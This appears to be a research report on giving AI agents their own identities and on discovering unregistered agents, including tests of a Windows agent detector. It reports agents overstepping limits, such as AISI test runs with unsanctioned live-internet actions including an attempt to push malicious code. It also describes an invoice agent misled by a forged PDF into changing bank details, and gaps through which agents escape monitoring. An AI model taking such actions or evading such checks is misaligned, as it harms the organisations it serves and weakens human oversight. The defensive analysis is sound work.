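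The outcome depends mostly on two ordinary administrative choices: whether the owner field points to a real staff record, and what happens when a reviewer doesn't answer. Suspending the agent after one missed review would be safer, but it could delay payments to suppliers because somebody was on holiday. A backup owner and a few weeks' grace would avoid that, but would let an agent with no owner run a little longer.

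### Whether identity makes departures visible

The case for agent identities rests on an argument that looks simple:

1. Every agent has its own identity.
2. The logs attribute every action to the agent that took it.
3. The organisation has written down each agent's intended scope.
4. Therefore, the organisation can see when an agent departs from its scope.

Shadow agents don't have their own identities, and assigning identities is complicated even for registered agents. An agent may start several helper agents that each run for a minute. If they share its identity, the logs can't show which helper made a mistake. If each has its own, the registry fills with thousands of identities for helpers that no longer exist. Booth and colleagues ask whether an agent's identity data should last or change with each task, but they don't answer the question.

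An agent's identity may also be impossible to trace to anyone responsible for it. The Model Context Protocol used dynamic client registration, in which a program could register itself with a server and receive credentials. South criticises this method because, with an open registration page, it creates large numbers of clients with no link to a developer or an accountable organisation. Each client has a distinct identifier, but an investigator who finds one still doesn't know whom to contact.

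**Logs can attribute an agent's actions to the wrong party.** This happens when an agent runs under a user's account on a trusted device, even if nothing has been broken into. Suppose a company checks that each sign-in comes from a managed laptop, in the usual country, by an employee who has completed a second login step. A clerk passes these checks in the morning. An agent on the clerk's laptop then uses the open session and passes too, because the laptop and the clerk still meet every condition. The logs attribute the agent's work to the clerk.

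Thakker would rule out borrowed logins partly for this reason. NIST recognises that developers like to run agents locally and recommends confining these agents, for instance in a container that limits which files and programs they can reach. That would reduce the damage, but the company would still need to give the agent its own credential to see it in the logs. A business that deals with the public has less control, and NIST says it may struggle to distinguish a customer from an agent that the customer has given a password.

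An attacker can also steal an agent's credential and act under its name, so that the logs attribute the attacker's actions to the agent. Binding tokens to private keys makes this harder, but an intruder who controls the agent's machine may be able to use the key too.

**The organisation has written down the intended scope.** A registry usually has room for a sentence or two about an agent's purpose, and software can do little to enforce a purpose like "draft invoices for approval". Organisations can turn part of such a purpose into permissions. Thakker would let an agent propose a change to a company's infrastructure but require a separate permission to apply it. NIST mentions Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension for detailed permissions, which could let the invoice agent draft a payment to one supplier up to a stated amount.

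Some limits will still be unwritten. In October 2026 three US agencies published practices for handling incidents while training or testing agents. Their definition of a "control incident" covers agents that compromise "explicit or implicit policies", according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. Implicit policies can include limits that an owner never stated, which a program that compares actions with the registry can't check. Desai told PCQuest that an employee may realise that a permitted action falls outside the job, but nobody can assume that an agent will.

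An organisation may not notice that an agent has departed from its purpose, even when the agent has its own identity, the logs are accurate and the registry states that purpose. Imagine that the invoice agent meets all three conditions and is also allowed to edit supplier records so that it can correct addresses. It reads a PDF with a forged notice that a supplier has changed banks, and it replaces the supplier's account number. The purchasing system logs the change under the correct agent, whose permissions allow it.

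A person who read that log entry next to the agent's stated purpose would probably notice that drafting invoices doesn't include changing bank details. So the argument holds only if somebody or something compares each action with the intended scope and understands both, which an identity system doesn't do. The comparison is even harder when the agent exceeds its scope over several steps. Kurtz and Krawiecka warn that a series of individually authorised steps can lead to a result that nobody approved. For example, the invoice agent is allowed to read one supplier's price list and to send questions to another supplier, but it shouldn't include the first supplier's prices in the message.

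Tests of frontier models show that agents can exceed their boundaries using access they were permitted. *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* (Bhushan, 2026) describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge by the UK AI Security Institute. In 10 of them, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, including an attempt to contribute malicious code to a public software project. They didn't have to escape the test environment to do so. Bhushan attributes this to the agents' capabilities being broader than their intended authority. Giving each agent an accurate identity would have shown which agent took each action, but wouldn't have prevented it.

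Identity records also can't show why an agent acted. The three US agencies' category of "uninstructed" behaviour excludes actions that an adversary directed, such as through hidden instructions. The invoice agent could have changed the bank details because of the forged PDF, which would be an attack, or it could have made up the new account number itself. The purchasing system would log the same change in both cases, so investigators would have to read the PDF and the agent's conversation with the model to find out which had happened.

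Separate identities let systems refuse actions beyond an agent's permissions and attribute the actions that succeed to the right agent. If an agent exceeds its boundaries while staying within its permissions, separate identities make the incident easier to investigate, but someone has to notice it first.

### NIST's project on agent identity

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working on guidance for companies that want to put these ideas into practice. Its February 2026 concept paper, by Booth and colleagues, consists largely of questions and was open for public comment from 5 February to 2 April. The questions cover what data an agent's identity needs, whether to tie that identity to particular hardware or software, and how to issue, update and revoke the agent's keys. They also cover how an agent could convey the intent of an action and how to keep a log of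 actions and intent that nobody can alter undetected.

The paper proposes a demonstration using existing standards, including OAuth, SPIFFE and SCIM. The demonstration could cover agents that help office staff, handle security data, or develop and deploy software. It also aims to track where an agent's prompts and data came from, which would help with cases like the forged bank notice. The first stage leaves out external agents from untrusted sources, so it wouldn't help the supplier decide how its portal should treat another company's agent.

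The concept paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a conference talk announcement (Galluzzo, 2026). NIST drew on them for its August post, which describes shared credentials, broad permissions and excessive approval requests as old problems that agents make worse. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse, apparently the ones it had planned to apply when it published the concept paper.

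On 27 October 2026 NIST published ten principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, by Booth and three colleagues. Biometric Update summarises them in *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. Under these principles, each agent should have its own accountable identity, separate from the people it works for but traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and people should step in when the stakes rise. What an agent is allowed to do should be kept separate from what it decides to try, and there should be a record of its actions that it can't change.

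These principles address several of the gaps in the argument from identity, but NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet all of them. It plans to test them in demonstrations, then publish a practice guide with example systems and instructions for building them. In the meantime, it is accepting comments on a rolling basis through the project page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. The "SI" in the title stands for "super intelligence", which US federal agencies have had to use in place of "AI" since an executive order in September 2026.

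## Where unregistered agents leave traces

Identity records only help with registered agents. To find the others, an organisation has to search for the traces they leave. An agent needs a model to call, data to work on and a computer to run on, and somebody usually pays for at least one of these. The traces end up in identity systems, network logs, laptops and expense claims, and none of these covers every agent. Nudge Security, which sells discovery software, warns that a method for finding one type of agent may miss another altogether.

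### Consents

An agent that reads a user's mail through OAuth needs the user's consent, which creates a record. When a user consents to an outside program, Entra, Microsoft's identity system, creates a service principal for it and an entry in the consent log, according to Petri's *The Agents Entra Can't See*. Administrators can check both for programs they don't recognise. The article describes the "offline_access" permission as especially risky because it gives the program a refresh token, and so lasting access in the background.

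Okta's *Discover shadow AI agents using the SAM plugin* describes a browser plugin that captures each OAuth grant when the user makes it. The security team gets a list showing which program asked for access, which service holds the data and what the program may do there. The software labels the grants that involve AI, and the team can keep, reduce or revoke them.

The plugin works only in company-managed browsers, so it would miss a grant that an employee makes on a home computer, although the identity system might still record it. The label may also be unreliable for home-made programs, because a script that a clerk has registered as "Invoice helper" is presumably harder to recognise than a well-known AI assistant.

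The home-built invoice agent would appear in the consent records because the clerk let it read the mailbox, but its work on the supplier's portal would not, because it uses the clerk's open session there. Petri describes other ways an agent can sign in without leaving a consent record. A user can give it a password, or approve its sign-in by typing a short code on another device. The agent then signs in through one of Microsoft's built-in programs, so Entra creates no new service principal or consent record. The log shows an ordinary sign-in by the user.

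### Service accounts and keys

A non-human identity is an account or credential that software uses, such as a service account or an API key. An organisation can list these identities across its cloud services and business software and then look at how programs use them.

Astrix, a security company that is now part of Cisco, calls its version of this search "fingerprinting". *What We’re Announcing at RSAC 2026* (Mogilevsky, 2026) explains that Astrix monitors the use of non-human identities and, when the use of a credential suggests an agent, works out which agent it is and what it can reach. The method depends on every agent signing in to company systems with a non-human identity, so it would miss an agent that uses an employee's password or open session, as the invoice agent does on the supplier's portal.

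The invoice agent does use a service account for the purchasing system, but its requests there may look like those of any other script. Neither Mogilevsky nor Astrix's other account of the method, *Your AI Agent Inventory Is Wrong. Here’s How to Fix It* (Granot, 2026), explains which patterns of use would distinguish the agent from a script.

Access keys can turn up on people's computers. Help Net Security's *C1 adds shadow AI discovery to its identity governance platform* reports that C1, an identity governance company, scans for access tokens that developers have left unencrypted in ".env" files, which hold a program's settings. A key for a model provider suggests that some program on the computer calls a model, but that program could be an agent or a script that translates product descriptions. If an employee bought the key through a personal account, it won't appear in the company's account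 with the provider, and the file may be the only trace the company can find.

### Network traffic

Many companies send their web traffic through a proxy, a server that logs each destination, and compare the destinations with a catalogue of known services. Canale and Soulis give the example of Microsoft Defender for Cloud Apps, whose catalogue lists more than 31,000 applications and has categories for model providers and MCP servers. Defender can't discover an application that isn't in the catalogue. An agent that calls a major provider from the office will appear in the log, but only as traffic to that provider.

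The proxy can record that the clerk's laptop contacted Anthropic at 10:14, but its log doesn't show which process, or running program, opened the connection. The laptop's operating system has that information but doesn't include it in the packets it sends. An approved assistant and the home-built invoice agent therefore produce the same log entry if both use Anthropic's models.

Even the provider can be unclear. An agent can call its model through a reseller or through a relay with an unrelated name, and Encrypted Client Hello, a newer encryption standard, hides the server's name. Researchers can sometimes infer which agent is running from the size and timing of encrypted packets. Canale and Soulis point out that this takes specially trained models and gives a probability, without identifying the process or the user.

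According to Microsoft, a preview feature of its Global Secure Access service attributes an agent's traffic to a user, a device and a process, and labels the agent as shadow if nobody has registered it with Entra. To cover agents on laptops, an organisation has to install Microsoft's client program on each laptop and let the service decrypt the traffic for inspection. The feature would not cover an employee's own laptop without the client.

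Agents that use local models are even harder to detect. Ollama receives an agent's requests through a port on the user's own computer, so a network proxy can't log them. Microsoft still gives Ollama as an example of what its network discovery can find. Presumably it detects Ollama when Ollama connects to the internet for another reason, such as to download a model.

### Administration consoles

Staff also build agents inside business platforms such as Salesforce Agentforce, Microsoft Copilot Studio and Amazon Bedrock. Each platform keeps a list of its agents, which administrators can compare with the organisation's registry. Okta's *AI agent discovery* says that Okta's software connects to such platforms and collects each agent's owner, status and permissions. Microsoft's Defender portal similarly has a page that lists agents from Microsoft's own platforms and some from other companies' clouds.

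A platform's own list of agents is probably the easiest place to search, because the platform already labels each entry as an agent. Searching it is also necessary for finding agents that run in the cloud. GitHub's cloud coding agent, for example, edits files and runs tests in a cloud environment, so a search of the developer's laptop would find no trace of its work.

An organisation can list a platform's agents only if it knows about the platform and has administrator access to it. If a sales team signs up for an unfamiliar agent builder, the team has its own console, which the IT department can't open. Okta hopes to catch such agents through the consents granted to them. Mogilevsky says that platform lists also omit agents that developers build with programming frameworks, run in a code editor or host on the company's own servers. The invoice agent is a script on a laptop, so it isn't on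 any of these lists.

### Workplace computers

Canale and Soulis built an open-source detector for Windows computers and, in the process, sorted the agents they found into nine classes:

- Command-line coding agents, such as Claude Code and Gemini CLI
- Desktop agents, such as Claude Desktop and the ChatGPT application
- Code editors built around AI, such as Cursor and Windsurf
- Assistants that run inside another code editor, such as GitHub Copilot and Cline
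- Programs that run models locally, such as Ollama and LM Studio
- Browsers and browser extensions with AI agents, such as Perplexity's Comet
- Frameworks, the software libraries with which developers build agents, such as CrewAI
- Home-made agents, such as a script that calls a model in a loop and runs commands
- Supporting infrastructure, such as MCP servers, gateways and automated browsers

Some of these aren't agents by themselves. Ollama only runs a model, and an MCP server only offers tools, but finding either one may mean that an agent is using it. The classes also overlap, since Claude Code can run inside an editor and start several MCP servers.

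Canale and Soulis distinguish six layers of evidence and compare the traces two programs left in each. The programs were Claude Code, which was already in use on the first author's workstation, and a short Python script they wrote for their experiments.

| Layer | What it includes | Claude Code | Home-made script |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software identity | File name, install path, publisher's signature | The program claude.exe, in a known install path | None, because Windows shows only python.exe |
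| Runtime structure | Command line, related processes, loaded libraries | Two kinds of command shell | A command shell |
| Network | Open connections, the services at the other end, listening ports | A connection to Anthropic | A connection to Anthropic |
| Installation | Installed programs, extensions and software packages | An editor extension, a software package and a launcher script | None |
| Configuration | Settings folders, lists of MCP servers, settings that redirect model calls | Settings and data folders | None |
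| History | Windows' records of past programs, dates of history folders | Recent activity in its project history | None |

The script imitated an agent without using a model. Every five seconds it contacted Anthropic with an invalid key, which Anthropic's server rejected, and sent a harmless command to a shell, a program that carries out typed commands. This was enough to compare traces, but the script was easy to detect because its connection and shell were always present, while a real script might run for a few seconds and stop.

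The detector needed both the connection and the shell to conclude that the script was probably an agent, because chat programs also connect to models and many ordinary scripts run shell commands. It also had to recognise the service at the other end of the connection, since the same script would behave identically if connected to a service unrelated to AI. This was easy here because Anthropic publishes a range of internet addresses reserved for its API, but many other providers share addresses with unrelated websites.

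The invoice agent might leave even fewer traces. It could read mail and query the purchasing system with web requests from its own process, without starting a shell. The detector could then find it only by its connection to the model provider or, if it used a local model, by a connection to Ollama's port.

A software inventory would miss both scripts. Companies' security software typically builds its inventory from Windows' list of installed programs and from files on the disk, and refreshes it every few hours. A script has no installer to create the entries that the inventory depends on, because it is just a text file that Python opens. The inventory lists Python, and Windows' history records that python.exe ran, but neither identifies an agent, because thousands of harmless scripts also use Python. Even when the inventory lists an AI product, it doesn't show whether anyone uses it.

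Traces on disk can also mislead. An earlier version of the detector reported remains of GitHub Copilot's command-line agent on a computer that didn't have it, because Copilot's editor version had started using the same folder. In another scan, the detector found background services belonging to Claude Desktop and OpenAI's Codex application. These run whether or not anyone is using the applications, so a report can list an agent as "active" when nobody is using it.

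A search of this kind misses some agents on a laptop. Windows can run Linux programs in a virtual machine called WSL 2, and the Windows lists of processes and connections don't include those inside it. The detector also doesn't read the lists of MCP servers that developers keep in individual project folders, only those in the user's profile.

Canale and Soulis developed their classes and layers from their own catalogue of 39 tools, so these reflect what the two knew to look for. OpenClaw, a personal agent that can run commands and edit files, appeared after they had designed the catalogue. Until someone adds it to the catalogue, the detector can find it only by the general signs it would use to find a home-made script.

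### Expense records

Petri mentions "the brand-new Mac Mini on someone's expense report", a computer an employee bought just to run an agent. The employee enrols it as a trusted company device, so the agent passes the sign-in checks as the employee. The expense claim at least shows that the employee bought another computer.

The finance department could look for unregistered agents by searching card statements and expense claims for model providers, AI subscriptions and unexplained hardware. There seems to be little other published work on this method, but it would be simple. If the clerk pays for the invoice agent's model use and claims the money back, the claim records a name, a date and an amount. It doesn't show what the agent does or which systems it can access, so somebody would have to ask the clerk.

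A search of the company's spending records would miss free software, anything employees pay for themselves, and agents that use a key the company already pays for. Free tools are a big gap. Canale and Soulis cite a 2025 survey of 48,000 people in which 70% of employees who used AI at work relied on free public tools, while 42% used tools their employer provided. The survey covered AI tools in general, and the share may differ for agents, which can use far more model tokens than a person chatting.

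### How three products search

Microsoft, Okta and Astrix each sell products that combine several of these searches. Almost all the evidence for what these products can find comes from the companies themselves, and nobody independent appears to have published a test of the discovery features.

**Microsoft Defender for Endpoint** searches workplace computers for AI agents. Microsoft's documentation lists 23 supported entries, including Claude Code, Cursor, Ollama Desktop and OpenClaw. Defender also finds the MCP servers configured for these agents where it can, according to Microsoft. Canale and Soulis quote documentation stating that Defender can identify an agent when it observes the agent's process running. Home-made scripts aren't on Microsoft's list, and Canale and Soulis found no description of a way to detect them.

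Defender counts each combination of user, device and type of agent once. If a developer runs Claude Code in 15 project folders on one laptop, the inventory has a single entry, so there can be far fewer entries than running agents. Each entry includes the user, the associated process, the date Defender first detected the agent and whether the agent approves its own actions. Security staff can also trace which sensitive systems the agent might reach through its user's permissions, though this doesn't show whether it has reached them.

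Microsoft states that the feature is only for discovery and investigation and doesn't raise alerts. It requires a Plan 2 licence and Windows devices connected to Defender. A Microsoft blog post claims that discovery also works on macOS, which would matter for the employee with the Mac Mini, but the documentation mentions only Windows. In June 2026, the analyst firm Directions on Microsoft (2026) described the feature as a preview that it expected to arrive in the second half of the year.

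Microsoft has a separate "Shadow AI" page for administrators. Microsoft (2026) announced the page in May, with OpenClaw as the first agent it could find. According to Microsoft's instructions, it covers only Windows devices enrolled in Intune, the company's device-management service. Canale and Soulis report that the page was later able to find ChatGPT Desktop, Claude Desktop and Ollama as well.

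Okta introduced its agent discovery in February 2026 (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Its main contribution is the plugin that captures consents. DQ Channels' *Okta launches Agent Discovery in ISPM to combat shadow AI risks* repeats the company's claim that this reveals a connection before it becomes a more complex one between the underlying systems. The claim is plausible for a tool that an employee connects through a managed browser, but an agent that starts with an API key never asks for consent.

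Okta relies on data from CrowdStrike, another company's security software, to find agents on laptops. Okta says this connection is in early access and plans to add its own Okta Verify program as a source. A customer without CrowdStrike would therefore see the consents and the platform lists, but not yet the agents on its laptops.

**Astrix** advertises four ways to find agents. It collects lists of agents from AI platforms, and it fingerprints agents through their non-human identities. For laptops, it reads data from security products the customer already has, including CrowdStrike, SentinelOne and Microsoft Defender, according to Help Net Security's *Astrix advances AI agent security platform to govern shadow and enterprise agents*. It can also use network sensors and browser extensions. The last method, "Bring Your Own Service", lets customers connect home-made or unusual services that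 Astrix doesn't support by default.

Astrix probably still misses some agents with this addition, although Mogilevsky claims that "No agent falls outside the inventory." A customer can connect an unusual service only after learning that it exists, and Astrix can't get data from a laptop that has none of the supported sensors. Even on a laptop with a sensor, someone has to decide whether python.exe talking to a web service is an agent.

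### Which agents each search can find

In general, an agent that reaches more systems leaves more records. A script that runs inside WSL 2, uses a local model and sorts invoices a clerk has already downloaded might leave no trace in these searches except a log entry for the model download. But it can do little harm beyond the files it can open. An agent that works through an employee's session is more worrying, because it has wide access and the records show its actions as the employee's.

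The table shows which kinds of agent each place to search can reveal. The first column combines four of Canale and Soulis' classes: command-line agents, desktop agents, AI editors and editor assistants. Frameworks and home-made agents also share a column. The last column adds agents that run on a cloud platform, which their study excluded. The entries are judgements from the evidence above, not test results. "**No**" means that searching that place would not reveal that kind of agent.

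| Where to search | Coding, desktop and editor agents | Local model programs | Browser agents | Frameworks and home-made scripts | MCP servers and other infrastructure | Cloud platform agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OAuth consents | If a user grants access | **No** | Rarely, as they can use open sessions | If a user grants access | If a user grants access | If a user grants access |
| Service accounts and keys | If the agent has its own | **No** | **No** | If the agent has its own, but it may look like any script | If the server has its own | Usually |
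| Network traffic | The provider, but rarely the process | Model downloads only | Mixed with ordinary browsing | The provider, unless a relay hides it | Remote servers only | Only with a special connection |
| Administration consoles | Company subscriptions only | **No** | Company subscriptions only | **No** | If someone registered the server there | Yes, if the company knows the platform |
| Workplace computers | Yes, outside virtual machines | Yes, outside virtual machines | Yes, as installed software | Scripts mostly while running; frameworks also as installed packages | In settings files or while running | **No** |
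| Expense records | Paid plans only | New hardware at most | Paid plans only | Bills for model use | Paid hosting only | Often part of a larger bill |

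## Whether behaviour alone can reveal an agent

A home-made agent has no product name or installer to search for, so an organisation might instead look for programs that behave like agents. Security software already catches unknown malware by its behaviour, for example when a document editor starts a command shell. For agents, the behaviour to look for would be staying connected to a model and running commands between the model's replies. Canale and Soulis argue that this behaviour alone can't identify an agent, because ordinary programs can do the same.

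### Behavioural twins

Suppose a developer's laptop is running two Python scripts. Each keeps an encrypted connection open to a server, sends it a request every few seconds and passes the resulting commands to a shell. One is an agent connected to a model provider, and the other is an installer connected to a package index (an online catalogue of software). A monitoring program that looks only at processes and connections will record both as Python, a shell and an encrypted connection.

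Canale and Soulis describe the observable footprint of a running program p as a pair:

x(p) = (β(p), ι(p))

Here β(p), the program's behaviour, covers which processes started which others, what kinds of process they are, what they do to files, and the number, duration, timing and volume of their connections. The other part, ι(p), is identity, meaning any text that names a particular product or service, such as a publisher, package, host name or address range. The names of generic components like python.exe count as behaviour because they indicate what kind of program is running, not which product.

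Two programs are behavioural twins when they behave identically but work differently internally. A detector that uses only behaviour as input gives the same result for both. If one is an agent and the other isn't, the detector either misses the agent or raises a false alarm about the other program.

The paper calls this result trivial. It follows from the definitions and doesn't show how common twins are. Real installers are rarely exact twins of agents. The command "npm install", for instance, downloads JavaScript packages over an encrypted connection and may run their install scripts in a shell, but its timing and data volume differ from an agent's. In practice, a detector needs to use such differences without flagging a lot of ordinary work. Developers run tools like this all day, and each false alarm takes up an analyst's time or interrupts somebody who did nothing wrong.

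Techniques for catching malware don't transfer easily to AI agents. An agent usually does what its user asked, with the user's own rights, so there may be nothing malicious to detect. Watching the process also can't reveal whether the organisation has approved the agent, because that depends on the organisation's policy.

### What a richer detector could use

The argument is limited because exact twins have to match in timing and volume as well as in their processes. A language model usually sends its reply in small pieces as it generates them, which a package index doesn't normally do, and an agent often starts a command just after a reply ends. Canale and Soulis accept that both patterns count as behaviour under their definition and that a better detector might use them, but they tested only simpler rules.

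Research suggests that the size and timing of encrypted packets contain a lot of information. Weiss and colleagues, whom Canale and Soulis cite, used the lengths of the pieces in which AI assistants stream their responses to reconstruct 27% of the responses and infer the topic of 53%. Providers have since begun to group the pieces and pad them to standard sizes. The attack in *Whisper Leak* (2025) infers the topic of a prompt from the sequence of packet sizes and the time between packets, and works even on some providers that group the pieces.

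Canale and Soulis also cite two results that seem to bear directly on finding agents. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) presents AgentPrint, which identifies agents from encrypted traffic with an F1 score of 0.866. AgentPrint divides the recording of a conversation into 1,800 time slices, counts the packets and bytes in each direction for each slice, and gives these counts to a neural network.

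To interpret the score, take one agent. Precision (P) is the share of recordings attributed to that agent that really came from it. Recall (R) is the share of the agent's recordings that the system attributed to it. F1 combines the two, and it is high only when both are:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Zhang and colleagues calculated F1 for each of 50 agents and averaged the scores, so rare agents counted as much as common ones. All 50 were popular "GPTs", custom versions of ChatGPT that people use in a browser. In the test that produced the 0.866 score, every recording came from one of the 50, and the system also had the traffic from other websites that loaded during the conversation. Without that extra traffic, the score was 0.824.

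In a harder test, the researchers added conversations with other GPTs, which the system had to recognise as outside the 50, and it still scored 0.848. But these were also ChatGPT conversations, and AgentPrint assumes that the observer can already tell when a conversation with the provider begins, for instance from the provider's known internet addresses. In Canale and Soulis' terms, AgentPrint starts with identity and uses behaviour to add detail.

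A separate test by Zhang and colleagues comes closer to what an organisation needs. It sorted conversations into five kinds, including plain text and calls to outside services. The paper gives a score of 0.924 in its main text and 88.9% in its appendix. Either figure suggests that traffic can help distinguish a chat from an agent using tools, at least on ChatGPT, but the test does not show that traffic could distinguish the agent from an installer.

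*A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) reports an even higher figure. Its classifier achieved 97.7% balanced accuracy in identifying which of ten models had produced a stream of encrypted traffic. Balanced accuracy is the share of each model's recordings identified correctly, averaged over the models, so guessing would score 10%. The researchers ran the models themselves and sent each of 60 prompts to every model 100 times. The most useful signal was the pattern of bursts, which are runs of consecutive packets in the same direction.

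All the traffic in that experiment came from language models. The classifier had no category for anything else, so it would have to attribute a package download to one of the ten models. The fingerprints also depended on the conditions. Accuracy fell from 93.2% to 69.5% when the researchers put extra instructions around the prompts, and to between 75% and 88.8% when they changed the setting that controls the randomness of replies.

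Pouryousef and colleagues also tried to infer which of ten kinds of task a team of agents was doing. Their classifier was 83% accurate when the teams it was trained on and the teams it was tested on were organised in the same way. Accuracy was 52% when one of those two sets had teams coordinated by a central planner and the other had teams whose members communicated directly. This suggests that home-made agents may be harder to find, since each developer may organise them differently.

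These studies make a richer behavioural detector plausible, but they didn't test one. Testing one would require recordings of real agents mixed with recordings of everything else that runs on a developer's laptop.

### How Agent Detector combines signals

Canale and Soulis' own program, Agent Detector, first identifies which processes are communicating with a model, and only then checks what those processes do. It runs once an hour, reads information that Windows already keeps, and doesn't read prompts or file contents. It can show the user a notice but doesn't block anything.

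Windows keeps a table of open connections that gives each one's process and remote address, but not the name of the service. Agent Detector has two ways to find the name:

- **The DNS cache.** When a program looks up the address of a named service, Windows stores the answer for a short time. Agent Detector checks whether any model service in its catalogue recently had the address in the connection table.
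- **A dedicated address range.** A connection to the range that Anthropic reserves for its API identifies the service even if the cache is empty.

The cache is weaker evidence because an unrelated website may share the address. Agent Detector therefore assigns low confidence to a match from the cache and medium confidence to a match with a dedicated range. If the connected process also has a shell or an interpreter such as Python among its children or grandchildren, the program reports a "probable agent" with medium confidence. It applies the same rule to processes that use a local model, which it recognises by the port.

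Agent Detector also looks for traces that agents leave in settings, installed software and Windows' history, which it can find without a live connection. For example, a setting that redirects model calls to an unknown address suggests an intermediary. The program groups everything it detects about a given tool and user into one finding, and marks the tool as active, recently used, installed or left over from an old installation.

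### The test

Canale and Soulis tested Agent Detector on the first author's laptop. The main comparison used 24 small setups. Twelve were synthetic agents written in Python, Node.js or PowerShell. Three were AI components that aren't agents by themselves: a process that loads software for running models, an MCP server, and a program that contacts a model but has no tools. The other nine were harmless workloads. Three of these ran the agents' scripts but contacted services unrelated to AI, five were ordinary developer tasks, and one was a script that had inherited a setting for model calls but made none.

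Agent Detector was compared with three simpler detectors. A signature detector looked for the names of known AI programs. The "interpreter rule" flagged any interpreter, such as Python, that had a connection on the port normally used for encrypted web traffic and a shell among its child or grandchild processes. The "any-process rule" flagged any program that met the same two conditions.

Each setup ran for eight seconds before a 24-second observation period. The simpler detectors checked about once a second, while Agent Detector scanned three times. Everything was repeated five times with an ordinary user's rights, and a detection counted if it occurred in most of the runs. For Agent Detector, only findings of medium or high confidence counted.

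| What was running | Number | Interpreter rule | Any-process rule | Agent Detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents using Anthropic's API and a shell | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Agent in a program missing from the interpreter rule's list | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Agents using providers with shared addresses | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4, one of them in only 3 of 5 runs |
| Agent using an intermediary named in its settings | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
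| Agent using a local model | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Agent driving a browser, without a shell | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Agent with intermittent connections | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1, in only 3 of 5 runs |
| **All agents** | **12** | **9** | **10** | **12** |
| AI components | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Behavioural twins | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| "npm install" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Other harmless workloads | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The signature detector found none of the agents, because none was a known product. The two behavioural rules flagged every twin, as the argument implies, and also "npm install", which was not designed to resemble an agent. Among the laptop's other processes, the any-process rule flagged a real coding agent, the developer's code editor and Windows Explorer. All three had encrypted connections and had started shells.

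Agent Detector had a precision and recall of 1.00. The interpreter rule had a precision of 0.69 and a recall of 0.75, and the any-process rule had 0.71 and 0.83. When run with administrator rights, Agent Detector found 11 of the 12 agents. In all five runs it missed the agent that connected intermittently, which the authors traced to the timing of the scans rather than to the extra rights.

Agent Detector got its perfect score after Canale and Soulis fixed two problems they had seen in earlier results. An early version wrongly flagged the script with the inherited setting, and a later one missed all four agents that used shared addresses. Those five setups therefore show that the corrections work, but they aren't fair tests of how the program would handle new cases.

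The scoring also used a loose definition of finding an agent. Only ten of the 12 agents triggered Agent Detector's "probable agent" rule. Agent Detector reported the other two, the browser-driving agent and the intermittent one, because they connected to Anthropic, and it reported the program without tools for the same reason. If only the "probable agent" rule counts, Agent Detector found as many agents as the any-process rule did, but without the false alarms.

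The test also could not show whether timing would separate agents from their twins. The synthetic agents used invalid keys, so they never received the streamed replies that a richer behavioural detector would look for.

### How quickly the evidence disappears

The setups gave Agent Detector an advantage, because each scan came within seconds of an agent starting. In normal use, up to an hour may pass before the scan.

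Canale and Soulis tested how long Agent Detector could identify a service from the DNS cache. In each of three trials, they ran an agent for each of four providers with shared addresses. The agents kept their connections open for six minutes while Agent Detector scanned every 15 seconds. It could identify the service only until the stored answer expired, which took between two and five minutes for Mistral, OpenRouter and Groq. OpenAI's answers last at most a minute, and its connection was identifiable for 55 seconds in one trial, ten seconds in another and not at all in the third. An agent that keeps one connection open doesn't need to look up the name again, so an hourly scan will usually miss it.

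Agents that reconnect often create fresh cache entries, but they may be disconnected when the scan happens. The intermittent agent contacted Anthropic every ten seconds, closed its connection five seconds after each call and used a new shell each time. Of 40 scans at random intervals, 15 detected it (38%, with a 95% confidence interval of 23% to 54%). Only four scans caught the connection and a shell together, and both would have been required for detection if the agent had used a provider with shared addresses.

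A detection rate of 38% per scan could be enough to find a busy agent. If an agent worked like this for eight hours and the hourly scans were independent, the chance of finding it at least once would be about 98%. If it worked for only ten minutes a day, the chance of finding it that day would be about 6%, because on most days no scan would happen while it was running.

Scanning more often would take little processor time. Over 100 scans, the median time was 154 milliseconds, with 406 milliseconds of processor time spread across several cores. A scan every five minutes would therefore use about two minutes of processor time a day. It would still miss some agents that run for a few seconds. Agent Detector missed one that ran for five seconds and stopped before the scan.

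Continuous logging would be better for finding agents that run only briefly. Microsoft's Sysmon, a Windows monitoring tool, can record each new process, connection and domain name lookup as it happens. An organisation could then search for any process that looked up a model provider's domain and afterwards started a shell, even if both had finished. Canale and Soulis suggest this rule but didn't test it. Continuous logging would require collecting and storing much more data, and it wouldn't find an agent that was installed but never ran.

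Agent Detector also missed an agent that reached its model through an intermediary not in the catalogue. The behavioural rules did flag it, because they don't depend on identifying the service an agent connects to. Behaviour alone produces too many false alarms to identify agents, but it can give a person leads to investigate. Someone determined to hide an agent could still do so. Canale and Soulis designed the program for employees who aren't trying to hide agents, and acknowledge that a user who controls the computer can get around it.

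### From one laptop to a fleet

The test establishes some causes of failure quite firmly, regardless of how many programs it included. A rule that checks only for an encrypted connection and a shell will also flag a non-agent program that uses both, on any computer, and a rule that requires an outside connection will miss an agent that runs on a local model.

Agent Detector raised no false alarms in nine harmless workloads, but even with a random sample of that size, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about a third at the usual 95% confidence level. The workloads also weren't a random sample, since they were chosen partly to expose weaknesses in the behavioural rules. The confidence intervals for the different detectors overlap as well.

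Precision depends heavily on how common agents are. The interpreter rule's precision of 0.69 comes from a test with more agents than harmless workloads. If a company's laptops ran 100 harmless workloads for every agent, in the same mix as the test, the rule would have a 75% chance of finding each agent but would raise about 44 false alarms per agent. Fewer than 2% of its alarms would be correct. A real company would have a different mix of workloads, perhaps with fewer twins, but nobody has measured that mix.

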